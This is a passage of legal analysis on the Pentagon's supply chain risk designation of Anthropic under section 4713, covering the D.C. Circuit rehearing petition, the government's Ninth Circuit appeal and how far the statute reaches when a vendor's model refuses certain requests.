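An unreliable product is not necessarily a supply chain risk. Lawfare's analysis accepts that the government had real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor, but still concludes that the designation went beyond the statute. If a deliberate limit on what a product will do counts as manipulation, the definition of a supply chain risk could cover OpenAI's filters and any model that refuses to help make nerve gas. The requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available might limit the definition's reach, but only if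 courts insist on real reasons why testing, a second supplier or an ordinary termination would not be enough.

The best reply is that the department can choose not to install Claude on its own systems but may not know which of its suppliers' products depend on it. Ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not remove Claude from those products, whereas section 4713 lets the department exclude a company from subcontracts as well. That is a good reason for Congress to have created the power, and perhaps for the department to use it against a model that failed its tests. The department had not reported such a failure when it designated Anthropic. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department used this rare power instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

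### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier cases. The Hesai decision may be one such conflict, since the same court had insisted on advance notice there five weeks before. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

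"Virtually unchecked" is somewhat overstated, because an agency must make written findings and a court can review them. But these checks are weak if a refused contract term and a few refused prompts are enough to satisfy them. The case was still open in mid-November, and on 20 November Morse still expected the full court to take it up.

The government has its own appeal in the Ninth Circuit, filed on 2 April against Lin's March injunction. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The appeal concerns only that temporary order, so the government would need to appeal the August judgment separately.

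Both rulings stand for now. Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation and blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while section 4713 still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. Lin's decision does not bind other judges, even in California. But every challenge under section 4713 has to go to the D.C. Circuit, so its September opinion will govern the next vendor that an agency excludes under that law, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.
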